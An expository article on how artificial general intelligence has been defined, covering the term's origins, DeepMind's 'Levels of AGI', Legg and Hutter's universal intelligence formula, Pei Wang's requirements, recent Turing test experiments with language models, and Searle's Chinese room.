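# Principles-Based Definitions of Artificial General Intelligence

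## What the term AGI has meant, and what it is to define it by principles

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to an AI system at least as capable as people across most tasks. This rough definition is fairly uncontroversial, but researchers disagree about which tasks count, which people to compare the system with, how reliably it must perform, and whether it must also learn, understand or have a body. The disagreement matters in practice because AI companies name AGI as their goal, forecasters predict when it will arrive, and some researchers treat it as the point at which extreme risks begin.

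One response is to list the requirements a good definition must meet before writing the definition itself. The result is a principles-based definition. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Google DeepMind, is the best-known attempt.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, written for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud argued that nuclear weapons had produced a stalemate and that newer technologies would undo it. If advanced AI could run military production without people, two roughly equal rivals would each feel pressure to start building up arms first. He used the term for AI that could match the human brain and take over such work, and he thought it might arrive within the first few decades of the twenty-first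 century.

The computer scientists who made the term popular did not get it from him. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind paper, says the AI researcher Shane Legg came up with it independently in 2001, as a title for a book that Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin published in 2007. Legg is a co-author of the paper, so this is partly his own account. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel gives more detail and different dates, placing the suggestion in "2002 or so" and the book in 2005. He writes that he thought the working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel "didn't love it tremendously", but he liked it more than the other options.

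Goertzel had two reasons for rejecting "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using for much the same thing. Its opposite, "weak AI", is a needlessly disparaging term for a chess computer that could beat almost anyone, and philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds. "General" recalled the g factor, the general intelligence that psychologists try to measure with IQ tests. But the word also had a drawback, which he recognized: no real system will ever be totally general, since every system handles some kinds of problem better than others. Anyone who defines AGI therefore has to decide how much generality is enough.

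The 2007 book, in a definition that Burnell and colleagues reproduce, described an AGI as a system with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control that could solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and learn to solve problems unknown to its makers when they built it. This definition doesn't mention people, while most later ones use human ability as the yardstick. Goertzel still regards the human level as an arbitrary point, as he told George Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (*Scientific American*, September 2026).

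The term has also come to imply more than it once did. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean artificial superintelligence, an AI well beyond human ability, or are wondering whether the machine is conscious. Musser concludes that AGI arrived several years ago by some of the older definitions, but that today's systems still lack essential faculties by others.

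### Why the definition matters

This can happen without any dispute about the facts, as it did with the chatbots of 2023. These chatbots, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Bard, were large language models, programs trained to predict the next word of a text. In an essay that year, Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig wrote that such systems were already AGI. They considered generality the key property, and the models could discuss a wide range of topics, work in many languages and learn a new task from a few examples.

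Morris and colleagues, writing in the same months about the same generation of models, agreed that the models were broad but not that they had achieved AGI. They argued that a model that can write code or do mathematics, but is not reliably correct, lacks enough skill at those tasks. They judged the models competent at some things, such as short essays and simple programs, and well below competent at most others. They therefore rated the chatbots "Emerging AGI", the lowest level above no AI on their scale, and marked the level that best matches most earlier ideas of AGI as not yet achieved. Further testing would not have settled the disagreement, because the two sides wanted the term to mean different things.

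Forecasts also depend on how the term is defined. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted and researchers then checked, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) discuss a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median forecast was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor". In one place, Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by noting that full automation would also require the economy to put the machines to work. In another, they note that answers to such surveys swing with the wording of the question. Either way, a reader told only that experts expect AGI by a certain year has learned little. They also report that in policy exercises held in 2024, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought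 they had.

A shared definition would not end the argument, though. Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training, using the same data and the same definition, still reach very different conclusions about timing and risk. A clear definition can separate such disagreements from merely verbal ones. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) call the failure to separate them an "illusion of consensus", in which people use the same term and assume they share a goal. They would rather the field dropped AGI as its guiding aim, but they credit Morris and colleagues at DeepMind with avoiding this mistake by bringing the disagreements into the open.

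### Three ways to define AGI

The simplest way to define AGI is to name a test and call whatever passes it an AGI. The most famous candidate is Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a machine has to pass for a human in written conversation. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists many others, including a Coffee Test, a Robot Student Test and an Employment Test, and concludes that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted. A test is useful because it produces a verdict, but using it as a definition requires problematic assumptions about the test.

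Anyone who defines AGI by a single test has to claim that the test is both necessary (nothing that fails it is an AGI) and sufficient (anything that passes it is an AGI). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed the task of working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. Passing this test is not sufficient, because a machine that cooks well might still be unable to draft a contract or follow the plot of a novel. Failing it may count against calling a machine an AGI, since ordinary people can make an omelette in a strange kitchen. But even whether the test is necessary is doubtful, because a brilliant system without arms would fail for reasons unrelated to its intelligence. Morris and colleagues think it unclear that passing even all five of the tasks Marcus proposed would be enough.

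Some definitions describe AGI in a sentence without tying it to a single task. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, thinks of AGI as a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain, according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, and in 2026 he expected it within two to three years. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that same year that AGI had already been achieved. But R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that he was using a modest working definition, an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Descriptions like these are easy to remember and convey an ambition, but they give an outsider little help in choosing between them. Hassabis's is much more demanding, yet it doesn't specify how to check whether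 a system has the brain's full cognitive range.

Defining AGI by principles means first listing the requirements that any acceptable definition must meet, then constructing a definition that meets them all. The requirements apply directly to the definition and only indirectly to machines. One such requirement is that a system's status should not depend on whether its maker has released it to the public. Only a definition can pass or fail this requirement, and one that counted only jobs already lost to AI would fail. A critic who dislikes the resulting definition can look for the requirement responsible and argue about that.

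Listing the requirements a definition should meet makes the reasoning behind it easier to inspect than a single sentence would, but does not make that reasoning correct. Each requirement needs its own defence, and two careful people could start with different lists and arrive at different definitions. A list may also be too loose to identify one definition. For example, "cover a wide range of tasks" is a sensible requirement, but many incompatible definitions would meet it.

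### The basic concepts

An operational definition lets a reader work out what observations would show that a system meets it. "At least as capable as a human at most tasks" is not yet operational, because two examiners could both follow it faithfully while choosing different tasks and comparing the system with different humans.

Capability is what a system can do, and process is how it does it or what the system is like inside. The AI researcher Joscha Bach was setting a condition on process when he told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the entire Internet. A machine that matched people at every task could still fail to meet that condition. Consciousness is usually a condition on process too.

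Performance is how well a system does a given task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given performance. A system can have one without the other. Musser gives the examples of a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. Generality is harder to define. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count eight different notions of it in machine learning research, including the variety of tasks, the variety of data a system can take in, and success on material absent from its training.

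Metacognitive ability concerns one's own thinking. Morris and colleagues include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Burnell and colleagues define it more narrowly, as a system's knowledge of its own cognitive processes and its control over them, and list learning as a separate faculty. A result on "metacognition" may therefore mean different things in the two papers.

Ecological validity is the degree to which a test resembles tasks that people face and value in the real world. Multiple-choice questions about medicine have less of it than an interview with a patient who describes her symptoms badly.

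A human baseline is the group of people, and their scores, that a system is compared with. Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, while Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The choice can decide the result. A mediocre programming system would beat most people in the representative sample, since most of them cannot program, but lose to most professional programmers.

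### "Levels of AGI"

Morris and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, first posted "Levels of AGI" in November 2023. They published it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024 as a position paper, which argues for a view instead of reporting an experiment, and posted a revised version in September 2025. The paper reviews the strengths and weaknesses of nine earlier definitions of AGI or related ideas, and draws from this review six principles that any definition should satisfy. It then uses the principles to build a table that sorts AI systems by performance and generality, with levels from no AI to superhuman. Morris and colleagues wanted a common vocabulary for comparing models, assessing and reducing risks, and tracking progress in the field, and they expected shared definitions to help policymakers and regulators set clear criteria of their own.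 Google DeepMind builds some of the systems that the table ranks, which is a reason to look closely at how each step follows from the one before. The paper does not fix the set of tasks for testing a system, or the share of them that it must pass to earn a given level.

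## Earlier collections of definitions and rules for judging them

Years before Morris and colleagues surveyed definitions to learn from them, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected definitions of intelligence and looked for what they had in common. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, instead started with rules for a good definition and judged candidate definitions by them.

### Seventy definitions and one sentence

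*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers 18 definitions from dictionaries, encyclopaedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Legg and Hutter argued that many of these definitions meant the same thing in different words. They thought it too pessimistic to conclude, as some people had from the long dispute over intelligence, that it can be roughly described but never defined.

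Legg and Hutter found three recurring features in the definitions they collected. Intelligence is a property of an individual agent interacting with an environment, it is related to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combined these into one definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They left out learning and understanding because they took both to be implied. An agent that couldn't learn would not succeed in many environments.

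The list leads to the sentence less directly than this suggests. The sentence is itself one of the 18 definitions from AI researchers. More importantly, in *Universal Intelligence*, a longer paper from the end of the same year, Legg and Hutter (2007) derived it from only ten definitions by psychologists. They picked these ten for what they saw as a similar perspective, so it is not surprising that the definitions have features in common. For example, Alfred Binet, who developed the first modern intelligence test, wrote of adapting oneself to circumstances, and Robert Sternberg wrote of skill in achieving whatever one wants in life.

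Legg and Hutter then considered definitions that looked different. They argued that their own definition already covered some of these. For example, a statement signed by 52 experts lists reasoning, planning, abstract thinking and learning from experience. Legg and Hutter replied that intelligence is the effect of having such capacities, so a definition need not list them. They dismissed other definitions as uninformative. Lewis Terman's "ability to carry on abstract thinking" only moves the problem to defining abstract thinking, and if intelligence were the possession of knowledge, a library might count as intelligent.

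Four of the AI researchers' definitions, including Wang's, were harder to accommodate because they require an agent to cope with limited time, computation or knowledge. Legg and Hutter considered such a condition "either superfluous, or wrong". They argued that if limits are unavoidable, there is no need to mention them, and that if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They added that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

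This argument is reasonable, but it is about what intelligence should mean and could not have come from a survey of definitions. Someone else could have read the same seventy definitions and kept the limits in their own.

### From the sentence to a formula

Legg and Hutter then expressed the sentence mathematically. In their model, an environment repeatedly sends an agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent takes an action each time. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when someone tosses two coins, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the money is the reward. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, but a good player would notice if the coins were biased and change the guess.

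The examiner conveys the goal by rewarding the right behaviour because a machine, like an animal, may not understand instructions. The agent always aims to collect as much reward as possible, but what it must do to get that reward depends on the environment.

The universal intelligence of an agent is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

The symbols have the following meanings:

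- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in light of everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward in light of the same history.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. This represents the "ability to achieve goals".
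- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that halves with each extra bit of program length, so simple environments count for much more than complex ones. Some weighting is unavoidable because a finite total can't be divided equally among infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter chose to favour simplicity because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A fourth-degree polynomial fits the four numbers equally well and gives 58, but that answer would be wrong on an intelligence test. An agent that prefers simple explanations will do well on average if simple environments carry most of the weight.

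A toy example with three environments shows how this works. The first rewards the agent for pressing the same button every time, the second rewards it for alternating between two buttons, and the third is chess. Suppose perfect play earns a total reward of 1 in each. The two agents are a chess program that can do nothing else and a simple learner that picks up easy patterns but can't play chess. The program lengths below are invented and far too short for real programs.

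| Environment | K (bits) | Weight | Chess program's reward | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same button | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Alternating buttons | 5 | 1/32 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Chess | 12 | 1/4,096 | 1 | 0 |

The learner scores 0.9/8 + 0.8/32, or about 0.14. The chess program scores 1/4,096, or about 0.0002. Legg and Hutter likewise ranked Deep Blue, IBM's top-level chess computer, below a crude learning program that keeps a table of which actions have worked, because Deep Blue would miss even trivial regularities outside chess. Their measure combines performance and generality into one number, and the weights determine how much each contributes.

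### What the formula leaves open

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so K is defined relative to a reference machine, an idealised computer that runs the programs. Suppose the reference machine in the toy case had the rules of chess built in, so that chess took only 3 bits to describe and the button games took 12 and 14. The chess program would then score 0.125 and the learner about 0.0003, which reverses the ranking.

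Legg and Hutter had a partial answer. Any general-purpose machine can imitate any other with the help of a translation program, so changing machines lengthens a description by at most the length of that program. This limits how much the weights can change, but the limit may not be tight enough to preserve the ranking. In the toy case, every program length changed by nine bits, which was enough to reverse the order. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the reference machine. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine is simple, but reported that nobody had found an elegant way to single out the right machine.

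The score also cannot be computed exactly. Proving that a program is the shortest description of an environment requires ruling out every shorter program, but some of these will run forever, and no general method can identify which. A search can therefore keep finding shorter programs without ever proving that it has found the shortest. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as "only asymptotically computable", meaning that approximations can get closer to it but no finite calculation can produce it exactly. They conclude that building a practical test from it is not straightforward.

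Legg and Hutter suggested testing an agent on a random sample of environments and replacing Kolmogorov complexity (K) with a measure that is computable because it also counts a program's running time. They knew of one usable test along these lines, the C-Test, in which people complete sequences of letters whose complexity has been calculated in advance. They objected that people taking the C-Test only have to spot patterns, whereas an agent in the real world also has to act.

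So the formula is an exact definition, but not an operational one. Legg and Hutter preferred to define intelligence properly and accept that tests of it would be imperfect, and they compared this to the definition of randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, which no finite set of tests can confirm. If they instead defined it as one that passes certain tests, somebody could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all. Similarly, if intelligence were whatever a particular test measures, an engineer could build a machine specifically for that test.

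That argument explains why a definition and a test should be separate, but doesn't show that this definition is the right one. Critics have mostly attacked the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is sympathetic to measuring intelligence by the quality of decisions across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the formula. This objection matters because the measure's rankings depend heavily on the weights. The "no free lunch" theorems imply that, averaged evenly over all possible problems, no method outperforms any other. Legg and Hutter replied that the theorems don't apply to their measure because it doesn't treat all environments equally. A reader who sees no reason to expect a simple world therefore has little reason to accept the rankings.

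Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object more broadly that any concept of intelligence involves a judgement about which abilities are desirable. They cite Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence as a technical definition that leaves this judgement unexamined. Legg and Hutter did say that their measure depends on no subjective criteria, which is hard to reconcile with their own discussion of the reference machine. Still, a preference for short programs is less parochial than a preference for one country's school subjects.

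*Universal Intelligence* also includes a table that rates eleven tests and definitions of intelligence, from the Turing test to Legg and Hutter's own definition, on twelve desirable properties, including validity, generality, freedom from cultural bias, independence from human judges and practicality. Several of these properties come from what psychologists expect of a good IQ test rather than from the definitions Legg and Hutter had collected. They conceded that some of the ratings were debatable and that their definition in its pure form cannot serve as a test.

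### Wang's four requirements

Legg and Hutter began with what experts had already said. Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a definition that would guide research, and doubted that existing usage could supply one. He distinguished a dictionary definition, which summarises how people currently use a term, from a working definition, which proposes how to use it. "Whatever AI researchers do" is a good dictionary definition of AI, and a journal editor could use it to decide which submissions to consider, but it wouldn't help a research team decide what to build.

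Wang borrowed four requirements for judging working definitions from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who set them out in a 1950 book on the foundations of probability. Carnap was describing explication, which means deliberately replacing a vague everyday concept with a more precise one for a particular purpose. Others have since applied the idea to AGI, including Aguilera Briones (2026) in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*.

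First, the new concept should be similar to the old one. Wang took this to mean that a definition of intelligence must apply to an ordinary human being, since people are the original example, but must also allow animals, machines and extraterrestrials to qualify. It shouldn't be so broad that it includes a program for sorting a list, which hardly anyone considers intelligent. It can ignore some uses of the word, such as when advertisers call anything new and improved "intelligent".

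Exactness requires a sharp boundary, or at least a way to determine degrees. This rules out defining intelligence using "mind", "thinking" or "consciousness", which are no easier to define. Wang preferred formal definitions for this reason, but warned that they don't remove all ambiguity. Mathematicians agree on the axioms of probability, for example, but disagree about what a probability is when they apply those axioms.

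A definition is fruitful if it helps researchers decide what to build, in particular which features of human intelligence a machine has to reproduce. Wang valued simplicity because he thought a simple concept is easier to use, but he did not claim that it is more likely to be true.

The four requirements can conflict, since a simpler definition may be less fruitful. Wang acknowledged that the final choice is a compromise between them, and that each researcher decides subjectively how much weight to give each one. He thought researchers would usually agree that all four are relevant, but not on how to balance them.

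### Five things a machine might imitate

Wang then sorted existing definitions by how they require a machine to resemble a human. He described the human and the machine as systems with a stream of inputs, a series of internal states and a stream of actions, and asked which of these must match.

| Type | What has to be similar | Example | Main difficulty, according to Wang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Inputs, internal states and actions | Simulating the brain | Excludes intelligence that works differently from a brain |
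| Behaviour | Inputs and actions | Turing's imitation game | Human behaviour also reflects human biology and culture |
| Capability | Solutions to particular problems | Doing jobs that people ordinarily do | Unclear which problems require intelligence |
| Function | The way a single input leads to an action | Separate programs for reasoning, learning and planning | The separate parts are hard to combine |
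| Principle | The way a whole history of inputs leads to a whole history of actions | Theories of rational decision-making | Many doubt that one principle could explain so much |

The difficulty with defining AI by capability is especially relevant to AGI, because so many definitions of AGI refer to tasks. If every problem a computer can solve requires some intelligence, "AI" is just another word for computing. If AI covers only problems that no machine can yet solve, each success removes a problem from the list. Wang added that people don't usually consider it intelligent to solve a problem by trying every possibility, even when this works perfectly.

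Wang thought the five types lead to different goals. He compared them to views of a mountain that looks like a range from one side and a cliff from another. He argued that designers who start from different views will build different machines, so progress towards one goal may not bring progress towards another.

The choice of definition can determine whether superintelligence is possible. If intelligence is the set of problems a system can solve, machines may well overtake humans, because their set keeps growing while ours stays roughly the same. If intelligence means following certain principles, a machine that follows them may be faster or more powerful than a person, but in Wang's view there is no higher kind of intelligence for it to reach. Researchers who disagree about superintelligence may therefore be using different definitions of intelligence.

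### Intelligence as adaptation

Wang's own definition, first published in 1995, belongs to the fifth type. He defines intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. He calls knowledge and resources insufficient when three conditions hold. The system has finite processing power and memory. It works in real time, so new tasks can arrive at any moment and a late answer may be worthless. It is also open, meaning it cannot refuse a task because the content is unfamiliar.

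For Wang, adapting means using past experience to predict the future and allocate limited resources. A system that adjusts sensibly to its experience has adapted even if the world then changes and the adjustment makes matters worse. Wang is closer here to Legg and Hutter than one might expect, since they also held that an intelligent choice can turn out badly. In their example, a stranger gives a player ten dollars each time the player says yes, but shoots the player on the thirteenth yes. Saying yes was still the intelligent choice, given what the player knew.

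The two definitions classify a machine with fixed abilities differently. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a computer that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Legg and Hutter accept that such a machine would be intelligent if its table let it succeed in a wide enough range of environments, because they measure capability and ignore process. The machine would have no intelligence by Wang's definition, because he considers an unchanging ability to be the opposite of intelligence. He calls such an ability instinct in animals and computation in machines.

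Wang admired the exactness and simplicity of Legg and Hutter's definition, but thought it did less well on similarity and fruitfulness. One of his objections concerned AIXI, the theoretical agent that achieves the highest possible score on their formula. Hutter had devised it earlier as a model of perfect decision-making. AIXI considers every possible environment and every possible future before it acts, so it would need unlimited computing power. Wang pointed out that every intelligence test he knew of has a time limit, and that people don't ordinarily regard exhaustive search as intelligent.

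Wang also objected that the agent in their model can change its rewards but not its environment. This is only partly right, because in the formula the agent's actions affect what happens next. But the agent cannot change the rule that governs how the environment responds, and Wang doubted that any single computable rule could represent the real world.

Both sides of the debate over limited resources appeal to ordinary usage. Legg and Hutter are right that nobody would call a rat cleverer than a person for having the same abilities and a smaller brain, but Wang is also right that people are unimpressed by a machine that tries every possibility. The requirement of similarity can't settle the matter, because the everyday concept supports both intuitions. Wang also appealed to fruitfulness. He thought that assuming scarce resources would lead to better designs, and offered his own reasoning system,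 NARS, as an illustration. This gives other researchers a reason to try his definition, but an example from his own work is weak evidence that the definition is better.

The *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published Wang's article and several replies. Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, complained that Wang had promised a definition of AI but defined only intelligence, and that his definition was really a theory of intelligence. Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, found the article thoughtful and well written but, as his title indicates, wanted a definition that covered more of the field.

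A third reply, *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, makes the more limited proposal that success at tasks should play a slightly larger role. This would bring the definition closer to how people talk about animals and human experts. It would also suit researchers who pursue general intelligence through deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards. Both reasons appeal to Wang's own requirements of similarity and fruitfulness, so one can accept his requirements and still reject his conclusion.

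### Which steps were choices

In print, Legg and Hutter argue from a survey of definitions to a formula, and Wang argues from requirements to a definition, but in both cases the end result came first. Legg and Hutter explain that they derived their measure from a ranking of agents that Hutter had constructed to fit AIXI, and Wang had proposed his definition more than two decades before the 2019 article. The survey and the requirements therefore serve to justify definitions they already had. This doesn't make the definitions wrong, but it is a reason to ask whether the same survey or requirements could have justified different ones.

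For Legg and Hutter, the answer depends on which definitions they treated as typical, their decision to leave out limited resources, and the preference for simplicity in their formula, none of which came from counting definitions. Wang left his main choice, how to weigh his four requirements against each other, to the individual researcher. He said less about why these four should be the requirements, beyond his belief that Carnap's requirements for a definition of probability also apply to other scientific concepts.

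Like Legg and Hutter, Morris and colleagues surveyed existing definitions, but they used their survey to derive requirements like Wang's. Those requirements therefore depend partly on which nine definitions they reviewed and what they objected to in each.

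## The reviewed definitions based on imitation, consciousness and the brain

The three oldest formulations that Morris and colleagues reviewed come from Alan Turing, the philosopher John Searle and Mark Gubrud. Only Gubrud was defining AGI. Turing wanted to replace the question "Can machines think?" with a clearer one, and Searle was describing a view about the mind that he then argued against. Morris and colleagues allow for this by also reviewing concepts that are only close to AGI, but some of their criticisms concern uses that the original author never intended.

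### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) declined to define thinking. He argued that if the meanings of "machine" and "think" depended on common usage, an opinion poll would settle whether machines can think, which is absurd. He replaced the question with a related one about a game.

A man, a woman and an interrogator play Turing's imitation game. The interrogator sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and has to work out which is which by asking them questions. Ideally they type their replies, so that their voices don't give them away. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often if a machine took the man's part. Later in the paper he gave the woman's part to a man. This is closer to the modern version, in which the interrogator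 has to tell a machine from a person.

The format allows questions on almost any subject but leaves out looks, strength and other physical qualities. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764 and, after about thirty seconds, gets the answer 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing doesn't comment on the error there, but later explains that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes because perfect arithmetic would expose it.

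Turing also saw that the game puts machines at a disadvantage. A man pretending to be a machine would fail at once, and a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a man does. Turing called this objection "a very strong one" and replied only that nobody need worry about it if a machine does play well. On this view, passing counts in a machine's favour, but a machine that fails may still be able to think.

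To pass Turing's test, a machine must fool interrogators as often as the man does, and there is no time limit. If interrogators went wrong in 40% of games between a man and a woman, for example, a machine would have to fool them in 40% of games too. People often take a different pass mark from Turing's prediction that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on a personalised version of the game, points out that this was a forecast about machines around the year 2000, not a pass mark.

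Morris and colleagues describe the Turing Test as perhaps the best-known attempt to make something like AGI measurable. They object that in practice it often shows how easy people are to fool rather than how intelligent the machine is. They add that modern language models pass some versions of the test, and conclude that passing it cannot be enough for AGI.

### What recent tests found

Some of these versions are much looser than Turing's. *Who are you?* describes one with more than 1.5 million players. In each game, a player chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model and guessed which it was, without a second partner for comparison. Players were right in 68% of games overall and in 60% of games against a model.

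Jones and Bergen (2026) brought back the third player in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, having first released results in 2025. Interrogators chatted with a person and a language model at the same time on a split screen, and after five minutes had to say which was the person. A model that nobody could tell from a person would be chosen as the person in half the games. Nearly 500 people took part, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, some of them undergraduates at the university and others recruited online.

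The two strongest models played both with and without a "persona" prompt, an instruction to adopt a particular human character and writing style. The baselines were OpenAI's GPT-4o and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. The table gives the share of games in which interrogators picked the machine as the human.

| System | With persona prompt | Without persona prompt |
|---|---|---|
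| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% |
| ELIZA | – | 23% |
| GPT-4o | – | 21% |

With the prompt, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 significantly more often than the real person. LLaMa's 56% was not significantly different from an even split. Jones and Bergen count three systems that reached at least 50% when suitably prompted. UC San Diego reports that models also passed in a separate replication with fifteen-minute conversations. The undergraduates did slightly better than the online participants, possibly because they could ask each other about the campus.

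These figures support the complaint about the test better than the passes alone do. Interrogators picked ELIZA as the human slightly more often than GPT-4o, which can do far more. GPT-4.5 doubled its score when it had a character to play, although the character made it no better at mathematics or law. Benjamin Bergen told UC San Diego that the models won by making mistakes as a human would, a tactic Turing had foreseen for arithmetic. Bergen also said that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

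The evidence that people are easy to fool is more mixed, since interrogators correctly identified ELIZA as a machine in about three quarters of the games. Turing's forecast has come true, though, roughly 25 years late. Interrogators were right in only 64% of games with GPT-4.5, even when it had no persona.

Bergen also suspected that models are better at appearing human than at working out what it takes to appear human. A later experiment gives some reason to doubt this. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a three-player test in Finnish and asked ChatGPT 5.2 to write its own instructions. It described a Finn aged 18 to 35 who writes short and slightly untidy messages, sometimes forgets details, and avoids lists and constant friendly agreement. The researchers only added that it should match the length of the human's answer.

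Segersven and Henttonen had predicted that the judges would beat chance, because Finnish is less common in training data and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the written language. In 36 games, 17 final judgements were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. They counted this as a pass because the judges did not do significantly better than chance. That standard is lenient for such a small experiment, because judges who are right in 60% of the games they decide would still do this badly in about one in five such experiments.

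### Does a pass refute the test?

A defender of Turing can reply that these games were too short or the questions too easy. Turing's own example of convincing play resembles an oral examination, in which the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in a sonnet. The candidate answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the candidate objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner replies that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Mr Pickwick would not mind being compared to Christmas. Each question follows up the last answer, so memorised replies would soon fail. Turing wanted answers that were "as satisfactory and sustained" as these.

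Extra time does not guarantee this kind of questioning. The Finnish games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but everyone played judge and respondent at once, and judges asked only about five questions on average. They mostly relied on writing style or signs of a personality. In 23 assessments, judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, and were right in only two. Judges did better with questions that exploited known weaknesses of language models. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the outcome depends on the judges' knowledge of AI as well as on the model. They suggest treating the game as a test of whether a system can pass as a member of a particular community.

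So the passes show that fooling ordinary people in a short conversation is not enough for general intelligence. They don't show whether a machine would be generally intelligent if experts could question it for days, on any subject they chose, and still not tell it from a person.

Even that harder game would make a poor definition of AGI. The experts would measure ability through their questions, and requiring the machine to pass as human would only add a handicap. A machine that solved every problem in seconds would have to slow down and make errors, and one that refused to pose as a human would fail however capable it was. Anonymity has some value because it stops examiners from marking a machine down for being a machine, but they can mark answers anonymously without requiring the machine to pretend to be human.

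Morris and colleagues draw a different lesson, that a definition of AGI should concern capabilities, not processes. They say they agree with Turing that whether a machine can think is separate from what it can do. Turing did not separate the two completely. He called the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but he also presented the imitation game as closely related to it.

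The lesson doesn't follow from the test's failure either, because the test already ignores processes. The interrogator sees only typed answers. If systems without general ability can pass such a test, one could respond by choosing better tasks or by looking inside the machine. Wang's distinction between behaviour and capability fits the evidence better, because a machine does well on the test by resembling a person, while an AGI is supposed to succeed at tasks.

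The argument also assumes that the models that pass the test are not AGIs. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who thought the models of 2023 were already AGIs, could accept that models pass the test and still keep it. The persona results are a better reason to reject the test because they don't depend on that assumption. The same model passes or fails depending on its instructions, so the score can't measure its general ability.

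### Searle's strong AI

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) distinguished two views of what computers contribute to the study of the mind. According to "weak AI", a computer is a powerful tool for testing hypotheses about how people think. According to "strong AI", a computer with the right program "really is a mind" and literally understands things.

Searle attacked strong AI with a thought experiment called the Chinese room. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of rules for manipulating Chinese characters. Chinese speakers outside pass in written questions. By following the rules, the person passes back answers that a fluent speaker might have given, but doesn't understand a word. A computer running a program also only manipulates symbols by rules. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* identifies the central premise as that syntax,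 the rules for arranging symbols, is not enough for semantics, their meaning.

Searle accepted that machines can think, since he considered the brain a machine that does. He concluded that no program is enough by itself to produce thought, and that an artificial mind would need causal powers equal to the brain's.

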